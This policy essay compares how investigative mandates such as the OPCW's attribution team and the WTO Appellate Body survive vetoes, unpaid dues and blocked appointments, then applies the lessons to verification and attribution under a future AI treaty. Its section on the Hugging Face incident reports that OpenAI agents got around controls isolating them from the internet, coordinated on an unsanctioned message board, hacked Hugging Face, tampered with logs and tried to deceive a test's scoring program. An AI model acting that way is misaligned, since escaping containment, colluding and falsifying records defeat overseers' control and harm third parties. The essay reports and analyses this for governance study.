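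The IIT's share of the budget was about 3%, and opponents who could not remove it by amendment had to reject the other 97% as well. Losing the whole budget would have hurt some of them. China voted against both budgets, yet it relies on OPCW inspectors to check the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned on Chinese territory. The inspectors made 12 such inspections in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). If the IIT had depended on a separate budget, a third of the voters could have refused it without harming themselves.

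A budget vote is still a kind of renewal vote, because investigators cannot work without funds. But no single state can veto it, and members can hold it less often. In November 2025 the Conference adopted a single budget for 2026 and 2027 by consensus, and Russia only dissociated itself from the decision.

After losing the votes, Russia stopped paying for the team. In January 2019 Shulgin said Russia would not contribute to a special fund for attribution, which the OPCW was creating from its 2016 surplus. He demanded Russia's share of that surplus back and threatened to deduct it from Russia's 2019 dues. Nearly five years later the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia and several partners would continue to withhold the part of their dues that funds the IIT, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023).

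OPCW dues follow the UN's scale of contributions, on which Russia's share in 2019 was about 2.4%, so its part of a €2.5 million team would have been only about €60,000 a year. The IIT published two more reports after Zakharova's announcement.

### Not paying the dues

A large contributor can do much more damage by not paying its dues, which requires no vote. On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the Director-General, told the Conference that members had not paid about €20 million of that year's dues, roughly a quarter of the budget. TASS (2026) reported that she had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) quotes her as saying that the OPCW would also have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January if the money did not arrive very soon.

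The United States owed most of the missing money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that Dallafior told staff the "largest payer" had not made its full contribution, though she did not name the country. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) cites an estimate by Gregory Koblentz, an American weapons expert, that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026. By that estimate, it still owed €13.6 million, about two thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already spent its reserve of €8 million.

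The United States had supported the attribution decision, and nothing published so far suggests that it withheld the money because of the IIT. But the pause covers every division, and the plans under review include deployments to Syria. An investigation can therefore lose its funding when a government that supports it stops paying for the organisation as a whole.

Russia and Iran needed dozens of other governments to help them block an OPCW budget, and they failed twice. The United States caused a shortage alone, within a year, by not paying its dues. Iran, which had tried to block the 2019 budget, accused Washington of "crippling" the OPCW, according to Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026).

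A government that opposes attribution could do the same if it paid enough. China does pay enough, unlike Russia, since its share of the UN scale is now about 20%, close to the American 22%.

The Convention's penalty for non-payment takes effect slowly. A state loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the preceding two full years. If the United States has no older debts and its dues stay at €17 million, it could pay nothing more and still keep its vote until 2028.

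### Leaving seats empty

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, shows how a body can stop working while its mandate remains in a treaty. Its founding treaty, in force since 1995, provides for a standing body of seven people, three of whom hear each case. All seven serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. The treaty requires vacancies to be filled "as they arise", but WTO members fill them by consensus, so any government at the meeting can block an appointment by objecting.

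The United States began to object in earnest in 2016, when it blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member. From 2017 it refused to let the selection of new members begin. American officials complained, among other things, that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, treated its own past rulings as binding, and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. By December 2019 it had three members. Two of their terms ended on 10 December, after which too few members remained to hear a new appeal, and the last one left in November 2020.

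The vacancies also affected the lower stage of the system. A first ruling in a WTO dispute cannot become binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no members and leave the case unresolved. In 2025, 130 WTO members were still proposing, month after month, to start filling the seats, and the United States kept refusing. The European Union, China, Canada and others have used an arbitration clause in the same treaty to set up a substitute. More than 50 WTO members had joined it by 2025, but the United States had not.

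The WTO's founders protected rulings from obstruction but left appointments open to a veto. Members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the losing side cannot block it.

The IIT's investigators are less exposed to pressure over appointments, because the Secretariat recruits them and governments do not vote on individual names. On the Iran sanctions panel, by contrast, the Security Council never agreed on any members. The IIT still works under the Director-General's authority, however, and the Conference can appoint a Director-General only on the Executive Council's recommendation. If the Council treats that recommendation as a matter of substance, 14 of its 41 members could block it.

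This caused no trouble in 2025, when the Council recommended Dallafior in October and the Conference appointed her by acclamation in November, eight months before her term began. Her term ends on 24 July 2030. The Convention does not provide for a Director-General to stay on until a successor arrives, although the Conference's chair and vice-chairs stay on until theirs do.

### Russia's missing seat

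Russia says that supporters of attribution have used elections against it. In 2023 it lost its seat on the Executive Council, receiving 65 votes when it needed 66, according to TASS. In 2025 five countries competed for three Eastern European seats. Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine won them in a secret ballot, while the other regions filled their 17 seats without a contest. Russia received 51 votes that year and 46 in 2026.

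TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* reports that Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained in November 2026 that states with shared military and political commitments would now hold more than a third of the OPCW Executive Council's seats. Council decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a bloc that size can block a decision but cannot adopt one alone.

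Tarabrin also blamed an "unfair voting formula" that made Russia and its supporters vote for Russia's rivals. The result fits a rule that every ballot must name as many candidates as there are seats. Poland's 117 votes, Estonia's 111 and Russia's 46 add up to 274, or two from each of 137 states. If so, the 91 states that did not vote for Russia all chose both Poland and Estonia. Each winner would have beaten Russia 91 to 46 without votes from Russia's supporters, so the formula did not decide the 2026 election. It could have mattered in 2023, when the margin was a single vote.

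His deputy, Azar Dzhioev, gave the more serious warning that any member can now demand a vote to reject a nominee it dislikes, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*. Previously, each region agreed on its candidates. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, answered that a state that systematically violates the Convention cannot oversee it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. That is a fair reason to vote against Russia, but other governments could use the same practice against a country that supports attribution. A working group on the election rules could not agree on a recommendation in 2025.

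None of this has changed the IIT's authority, because the Executive Council cannot revoke a decision of the Conference. Russia had threatened almost five years earlier to withhold its dues, but losing the seat did not make it do so.

### Investigating without entry

Assad's government refused to recognise the June 2018 decision or to deal with the IIT. In the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the team had told members that it expected access to relevant people and places, but it could not compel the government to grant it.

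It therefore worked from the FFM's files and what it could collect outside the government's control. It asked other governments, international organisations and local groups for information and sought out victims and witnesses. For the 2023 Douma report, the team examined more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples and other items. Specialists compared satellite images, modelled how the gas spread and simulated how the cylinders fell. In this way it attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force before Assad fell.

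The refusal still did damage that later cooperation cannot undo, because no later investigator can examine the two cylinders from Douma. In 2021 Syria, whose authorities had been holding the cylinders, told the OPCW that an attack on a military site had destroyed them.

How much a refusal hinders investigators also depends on what they are looking for. A chemical attack leaves survivors, contaminated soil and munition fragments, and these were often in places that the government's opponents controlled. A hidden stockpile leaves much less evidence outside the state's control. OPCW inspectors found the undeclared munitions only after a new government let them look.

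Access stopped being the main obstacle once the new authorities began to cooperate. Dallafior travelled to Damascus in mid-October 2026, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). She announced the pause about five weeks later. For its first five years the IIT had funds but could not enter Syria. Lack of money may now keep its staff from travelling there, even if they are welcome.

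### How these methods compare with expiry

| Method | Who can use it | How soon it works | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a renewal in the Security Council | One permanent member | On the expiry date | A new mandate, which the same state can veto |
| Refusing the OPCW's budget | Just over a third of the states voting | When the current budget runs out | A two-thirds vote |
| Not paying dues | One large contributor | Within months, once reserves run out | Payment |
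| Blocking appointments by consensus | Any member | Over several years, as terms end | That member's agreement |
| Refusing access | The state under investigation | Immediately, but only for evidence it controls | A change of policy or government |

Refusing a budget is the weaker method because it takes a large coalition whose members must accept losing services they want. Refusing access slows investigators down, but it did not stop the IIT. Unpaid dues can take effect almost as fast as expiry, but they are easier to reverse because the team and its files are still there when the money comes. The IIT, by contrast, began work 19 months after the JIM closed and had to recruit new staff. If a funding gap lasted long enough for investigators to find other jobs, much of this advantage would disappear.

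The Appellate Body is the best evidence for the objection. Its mandate was in a treaty that no single government could amend, yet the United States put it out of action by blocking appointments, and for longer than the gap between the JIM and the IIT. WTO members could legally revive it immediately by agreeing on seven appointees, but they have needed American consent, just as supporters of the JIM needed Russia's. Where each appointment requires consensus, a permanent mandate does little more than keep the institution legally in existence.

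A renewable body also needs money, staff and access, so it faces the same threats as a standing body, as well as the renewal vote. A standing mandate may lead opponents to put more effort into other methods, as Russia did when it stopped paying for the IIT. But they could use those methods anyway, and withholding money was much less effective for Russia than its veto had been.

### Safeguards for money and appointments

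Assessed contributions, the dues each member owes under an agreed formula, give a body a firmer claim to money than gifts, which tend to arrive late and with conditions. In November 2026 Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026), but both sums were for particular funds, such as the one for work in Syria, and could not cover the general shortfall. Together they came to less than a tenth of that shortfall.

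Yet a legal debt is hard to collect from a powerful state. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed so much for UN peacekeeping that, under UN rules, it should have lost its vote in the General Assembly. Members avoided almost all voting that session so that they would not have to decide whether to apply the rule, and the following year the United States stopped insisting on it. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, did apply a similar rule. The United States stopped paying its share of UNESCO's budget, about 22%, in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine as a member. It lost its vote two years later but still did not pay. UNESCO cut staff and programmes but continued to operate, so an organisation can survive this kind of loss if it has time to adjust.

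A large enough reserve fund provides that time. The OPCW's €8 million reserve could cover about five weeks of spending. A reserve equal to the largest contributor's annual dues, €17 million, would have covered the whole American shortfall and some other late payments. Members could also cap each state's share of the budget, though smaller contributors would then have to pay more. With a 10% cap and an €83 million budget, a single state could withhold at most €8.3 million in a year, slightly more than the OPCW's reserve.

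The European Union has a good rule for refused budgets. If it starts a year without an approved budget, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. The European Parliament rejected the budgets for 1980 and 1985, and the Union ran on these monthly amounts until the institutions agreed. Under such a rule, 36 states in the OPCW's Conference could stop an increase but could not take away the investigators' existing funds. The rule would not have helped in 2026, when the OPCW had an approved budget but lacked the cash.

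The simplest way to protect appointments is to let office-holders stay until someone replaces them. Judges of the International Court of Justice do this under its Statute, and they also finish the cases they have begun. The court's predecessor had the same rule, so when the Second World War prevented the judicial election due in 1939, the judges in office kept their posts until 1946, although they did almost no judicial work during the war. With a similar clause, the Appellate Body would have kept its last members and could have continued to hear appeals.

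The clause gives a minority a new way to misuse its power. If 14 members of the Executive Council liked an outgoing Director-General, they could keep that person in office by refusing to recommend anyone else. Limiting how long the Director-General can stay, then holding a vote decided by simple majority, would reduce that risk without leaving the post empty.

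## What an AI agreement would need investigated, and whether fast change favours expiry

Protecting an investigative body's money and appointments matters only once the body exists, and states have not created one for AI. No agreement in force both limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build and provides for inspections to check compliance. Whether such a body should have an expiring or a standing mandate depends partly on how long the evidence of a violation lasts and how quickly the technology changes.

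### Where AI diplomacy stands

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. The announced terms give no duration, so either government can end the dialogue by not attending.

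Under these terms, officials can compare views and warn each other. Nobody may enter a data centre or rule on who caused an incident.

Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should use the talks to prevent misunderstandings and share best practices for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The written statements the two governments released do not include this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human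 control of military SI*), so an investigator would have no text to apply. Bessent also said that attackers use "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, an accusation that no international body has the job of testing.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and write an annual summary of existing research, which should inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can comment on incidents, but it cannot demand a company's records or name a violator. It described the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a framework for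 managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*), but Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Other efforts are either voluntary or still at the stage of talks:

- In Geneva, countries gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the effort fell short.
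- Governments and AI companies signed a French-led declaration on sharing warnings of serious incidents. It is non-binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.
- Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). A treaty is firmer than a declaration, but a mandate to cooperate on AI is not a mandate to police limits on it.

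The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it relies on those states to report on themselves.

### Checking limits and naming violators

An AI verification body would spend most of its time on routine checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes these checks most fully. It is a complete draft treaty by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty's main limit applies to training, the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

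The draft bans runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. States must update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

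*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) arranges the possible checks in six layers. Some are on the chips, some are outside them, such as taps on a data centre's network and sensors that estimate how much computing it does, and some rely on people, including whistleblowers. Inspectors could also re-run part of a declared job and compare the results with what the operator reported.

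These checks usually identify the responsible state without a separate inquiry. If inspectors find a banned run in a declared data centre, they already know who owns the building and which government has authority over it, much as nuclear inspectors do when plutonium is missing from a reactor site.

An attribution investigation becomes necessary when the location of the chips does not show who used them. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their draft holds each state responsible for what happens in its own jurisdiction, but somebody still has to discover the arrangement. The problem is realistic because Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their access to advanced chips there, AsiaOne reports. Cyberattacks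 are even harder to attribute, because an attacker can work through stolen accounts and other people's servers.

| Question | Main evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips does a state have? | Sales records, serial numbers, inspections | Years |
| Is there an undeclared data centre? | Satellite images, electricity use, construction records | Years, if somebody recorded it at the time |
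| What did a declared cluster do? | Training code and data, saved copies of the model | Until the operator deletes them |
| Who ran a banned training run? | Account and payment records, the model itself, staff testimony | Hours for some records, years for testimony |
| Whose AI agents attacked a system? | The victim's logs, the developer's records of its agents | Until either side overwrites its copy |

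A banned training run leaves only a model and some records on computers that the violator may control, with none of the physical traces of a chemical attack. The operator can copy the model to another country, delete the records and return the chips to permitted work the same day, so inspectors who count the chips a week later will find none missing.

The run can also be very short. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At the same rate, 16,000 chips would pass the banned level of 10^24 in about 17 hours. The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. If the two countries that control inspections then approve one, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A violator with a large cluster could finish the run and erase the records before its answer was due. Large clusters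 work less efficiently than this calculation assumes, but even a run ten times slower would take only about a week.

Investigators therefore depend on records that somebody preserved before anyone suspected a violation. If routine monitoring automatically stores these records out of the operator's reach, an attribution team can use them months later. Otherwise, even a team with a permanent mandate may find no records to examine.

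### How OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. AI agents are systems that pursue a task through a series of their own actions. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking abilities under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

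OpenAI itself discovered, partly by accident, that its own agents were behind the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It realised its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

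Hugging Face could study the intrusion and OpenAI could study its agents, but they connected the two only when they spoke to each other. If OpenAI had instead deleted its records and said nothing, an outside inquiry would have had to trace the intrusion back from Hugging Face's evidence. A government that ordered an attack would have strong reason to stay silent.

Four groups then investigated.

| Investigator | On whose behalf | Role or access |
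|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | Its own systems and staff, leading to a 37-page report |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | OpenAI | Checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents did |
| Hugging Face, with outside forensic specialists | Its own | Its own systems |
| METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks | Invited by OpenAI | Six days on OpenAI's premises, leading to a 91-page report |

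Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the page counts, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the specialists' role. While the work was under way, OpenAI (2026) named CrowdStrike as an adviser and METR and Redwood as third-party assessors.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the three members of the independent team, worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

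Their work shows why a second inquiry is worthwhile even when the culprit has confessed. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but the independent team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The team also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were unreliable because of spoofing, the faking of records, so an investigator who trusted every transcript would have got part of the story wrong. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents' attempts to deceive the scoring program included tampering with logs.

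### An inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI decided which days counted as the incident. It chose 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt, although the online version of the team's report lists 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope. Both periods begin too late to cover the origins of the behaviour, since CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced it to more than two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report also shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

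The outside team could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about how the company let it happen. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI for the early history. It deserves some credit for including the embarrassing facts about May and the missed warnings in its own report, since another company might have left them out.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would require investigators to be able to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted companies to give the kind of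 access that American air-crash investigators get, and suggested that legislation might have to force them to.

METR and Redwood had, in effect, a mandate from OpenAI, the party they were investigating. It gave them six days of access, covered a period that OpenAI defined, and included no right to return. Their position was weaker than the JIM's, because the Security Council had ordered Syria to cooperate. They still produced a useful report about six weeks after the attack, while the IIT needed ten months for its first. They were faster mostly because OpenAI cooperated, and investigators could not count on a government accused of breaking a treaty to do the same.

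The case also makes it harder to determine who is responsible. In Syria, investigators looked for the people who had dropped a bomb, but OpenAI's agents attacked without an order from anyone at the company. A treaty body would have to report separately whose agents they were, whether anyone had instructed them, and whether the developer had ignored signs of danger. The host government might be in breach only if the treaty required it to prevent such attacks. Biometric Update reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

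### What the proposed treaties provide

Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date and includes inspection powers in its text, so it would create a treaty-text mandate. A review conference meets every three years. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

However, almost every use of these powers needs fresh consent. The Executive Council that governs the treaty, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve each challenge inspection and decide whether anyone broke the agreement. It acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Disagreement would leave the mandate in force but stop investigators from using it against the two countries most able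 to commit a serious violation.

The authors reply that the agreement has to reflect the power of the two countries, and that both will insist on checking each other. The draft lets each country run its own verification and requires the treaty's technical staff to share all their information with both. This makes violations harder to hide. But it also means that an accusation against China would probably come from the United States, and vice versa, so other countries would have to choose whom to believe. Ukraine's evidence against Russia raises the same difficulty.

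A trusted finding is unusually important under this draft because it permits "Protective Actions", including military strikes, on credible evidence of a dangerous violation. The Council reviews the action after it has begun. If a government misidentified the owner of a data centre, people could die before anyone corrected the error.

The draft also leaves room for pressure over money and appointments. The Council's members pay the regular budget and choose the head of the technical staff by consensus. On a Council of two, either member could keep the post vacant, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

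Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead recommends that a treaty end after five years. He assumes that the treaty is between NATO's members and China and caps the computing power used in training. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

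| | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Review | Conference every three years | Parties consider conditions for relaxing the cap |
| Amendment | Consensus of the Executive Council | None recommended |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 4 months' notice |
| Who names a violator | The Executive Council, by consensus | No body recommended |
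| If states cannot agree | Treaty continues, but inspections and findings stop | Treaty ends |

Finke does not recommend a body to name violators, which is a significant omission. He assumes that the signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, so their main reason to obey is to protect their reputations. A violation damages a state's reputation only if others believe it happened and know who did it.

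Finke's discussion of AI incidents suggests another need for attribution. States might decide to relax limits if few incidents occurred, but a state that wanted to keep the limits could stage some. Finke cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, of which the compilers attributed 211 to malicious actors. Somebody would have to check who had caused the incidents before governments based a decision on such numbers. The JIM had to investigate a similar claim at Khan Shaykhun, where Syria and Russia alleged that the attack had been staged.

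An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification and allows withdrawal on six months' notice. If a government gave notice on the day an inquiry opened, and the inquiry took as long as the IIT's first, Scher and colleagues' draft would still bind that government when the findings appeared. Under the other two proposals, the government could leave four to six months earlier.

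Technical work on verification mostly does not address these choices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers methods of checking and sets enforcement aside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists an institution's powers, decision rules and handling of violations as subjects for future work. Separating these subjects is sensible while nobody knows which methods will work. But an attribution team needs both the records that a monitoring system produces and the authority to demand them, so verification methods and institutional powers will have to be considered together before anyone drafts a treaty.

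### Why fast change seems to favour expiry

Rules for AI can become outdated while the treaty is still under negotiation. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable, perhaps much more, by the time their agreement takes effect. If such improvements halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then five years after the treaty was signed a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would have taken 32 times the permitted computing at signing. If nobody updated the limit, investigators would mostly find breaches of an obsolete rule.

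Methods of investigation also become outdated. Counting chips works because advanced AI currently needs thousands of specialised ones. The paper acknowledges that enforcement might become much harder if a new approach needed far fewer. The false transcripts in the Hugging Face case are a more immediate concern, because investigators have relied on such transcripts to understand what an agent did.

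Finke adds that governments are likely to change their views on AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on other policy areas. That makes them more likely to insist on a way out before they sign, which is the strongest argument for expiry.

Still, a fixed term is a clumsy way to deal with ageing rules. Finke himself rates it low for "accuracy", meaning how well it tracks whether the danger has passed. He warns that developers who expect a treaty to lapse can use its last months to prepare for larger projects, and that lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure. If an attribution body had the same end date, a violator could also wait until investigators had too little time left to finish. If an inquiry takes ten months, violations in the last ten months of a five-year mandate, a sixth of the term, would go unattributed.

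Arms control offers two models for a first term. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation before the end, and the treaty has now expired. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

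### What could happen during a gap

The argument against expiry depends on how much a violator could achieve while no one had authority to investigate.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A banned training run on 16,000 H100 chips at full speed | 17 hours |
| Fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre so far | 4 months |
| American lead over Chinese AI models | 7 months |
| From the end of the UN's North Korea panel to its successor's first report | 13 months |
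| From the JIM's closure to the start of the IIT's work | 19 months |

Finke gives the construction time and the size of the American lead. The lead has changed little from 2025, when Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A gap as long as the one between the JIM and the IIT would give a country time to build a data centre, train a model there and overtake a rival seven months ahead. Even the delay of several months after the JIM's late renewal in 2016 could have been long enough to build the data centre.

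These figures need some caution because the largest planned data centres take at least 12 months to build, and a new building does not guarantee a better model. Routine inspectors might also continue working after an attribution mandate lapsed, and intelligence agencies certainly would. But the lapse would end the shared authority to demand records and publish a finding that other governments could trust.

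A successor could reopen the case. The IIT's finding on Kafr Zita still mattered to victims and prosecutors after nine years, but a finding on an AI violation would be much less useful that late, because the records might be gone and a government could already have used the model or copied it many times. Because AI changes quickly, a gap in attribution would do more harm than the same gap did in Syria.

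Both sides are right about the pace of change, but their conclusions apply to different parts of an agreement. Limits and methods need revision every few months. The power to investigate who broke the rules in force at the time needs revision much less often, because the question stays the same when a threshold changes.

Using expiry to keep the rules current would also require very short terms. A five-year term is more than eight times as long as the American lead, so a renewal conference would come far too late to correct an outdated limit. Six-month terms could keep pace, but they would require ten renewals in five years, as many as a body on annual terms faces in ten years.

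Scher and colleagues handle urgent changes differently. The head of the technical staff can change a threshold or the definition of banned research immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. This prevents an official from imposing burdensome restrictions indefinitely. But suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing, and the official lowers the threshold in response. China could veto the change, wait out the 30 days and resume training under the old threshold. A treaty of unlimited duration can therefore still let its most important updates expire by default.

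## Mandate clauses for an AI treaty, tested on one case

An accused government's ability to stop an inquiry depends on the treaty's duration, the voting rules, the sources of money and the location of the evidence. The invented case below shows how an inquiry would fare under four possible designs for an AI verification body.

### The case

A powerful member, Country A, appears to have hosted a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the agreed limit. The run used a data centre on its territory, but a company registered abroad had rented the chips. Investigators have spent six months trying to find out who was behind the run and need another six. They have satellite images and power readings, but the account records and training logs are still on computers in Country A. Country A and two allies want to stop the inquiry.

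The treaty works as follows:

- It has 60 members, each with one vote in a Conference that meets once a year and will next meet in three months. Decisions take two thirds of the votes cast.
- The verification body spends €100 million a year, including €5 million on this inquiry. Country A pays 20% of the budget and each ally pays 5%, in monthly instalments. The reserve is €10 million.
- Operators must keep all records relevant to an inquiry for as long as it is open.
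- A member can leave on 12 months' notice.

Only the training limit and the notice period come from a real proposal, the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Some tactics would have the same effect under every design. If Country A and its allies stopped paying, the body would lose €2.5 million a month and use up its reserve in four months, two months before the investigators could finish. The other members' dues would still cover the cost of the inquiry fourteen times over, so a rule that funds open inquiries first would keep it going. Blocking the next budget would take 21 votes, and the three governments have only three. Country A could also delete the records illegally, but that would itself be a breach and would look like an admission of guilt.

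### Four designs

**A one-year mandate that a body with vetoes renews.** Suppose a Council of 15 must renew the mandate within three months. Renewal takes nine votes, and any of five permanent members, including Country A and one of its allies, can veto it. Country A can answer questions slowly until the deadline and then veto renewal, which takes no other votes and no money. The duty to keep records ends with the inquiry, so Country A can lawfully delete them the same day. The investigators' half-finished file survives, but nobody has the authority to draw a conclusion from it, as happened with the JIM's files. Country A could also offer to renew the mandate if the investigators started again with different methods. Other members might accept, because without a renewal the inquiry ends, which is what Country A wants.

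**An open-ended mandate that two thirds of members have voted for.** To end this mandate at the next Conference, Country A needs 40 of the 60 votes, or 37 more than its own side has. If 24 members abstained, it would need only 24 of the remaining 36 votes, or 21 more than its side has. It would probably still lose. It could then refuse to hand over the account records, arguing, as Russia did about the IIT, that a vote of members cannot create this power. It would also say that it has no duty to keep records for an unlawful inquiry. The investigators would probably report on time but with a weaker finding.

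If the treaty text grants the power to investigate and an annex sets out the methods, Country A accepted that power when it joined, so it cannot call the inquiry unlawful. Under an amendment rule like the CWC's, removing the power would take 31 votes with none against, so a single supporter of the inquiry could block the change by voting no. Leaving the treaty would take Country A 12 months, and the investigators need only six.

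The annex is the weak point of this design. Suppose the investigators find that some logs are fake and want to use an authentication method that the annex does not list. Under a procedure like the one for the CWC's annexes, Country A could object and send the change to the Conference, where 21 votes would block it. Even an unopposed change would take about fourteen months. Drafters can avoid this by letting investigators use any reliable method and using the annex only to set minimum standards.

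**Members review the mandate periodically, and it continues unless a large majority ends it.** Suppose reviews take place every three years, starting at the coming Conference, and ending the mandate requires the votes of three quarters of all members. Country A would need 45 votes, 42 more than its side has. An open-ended mandate also continues by default, but here the threshold counts all members, so a member that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inquiry, and low turnout does not help Country A. However, each review gives Country A a fixed date by which to lobby other members. If a simple majority could change the investigators' methods at a review, Country A would need only 28 more votes to hamper the inquiry, so any changes should apply only to later cases.

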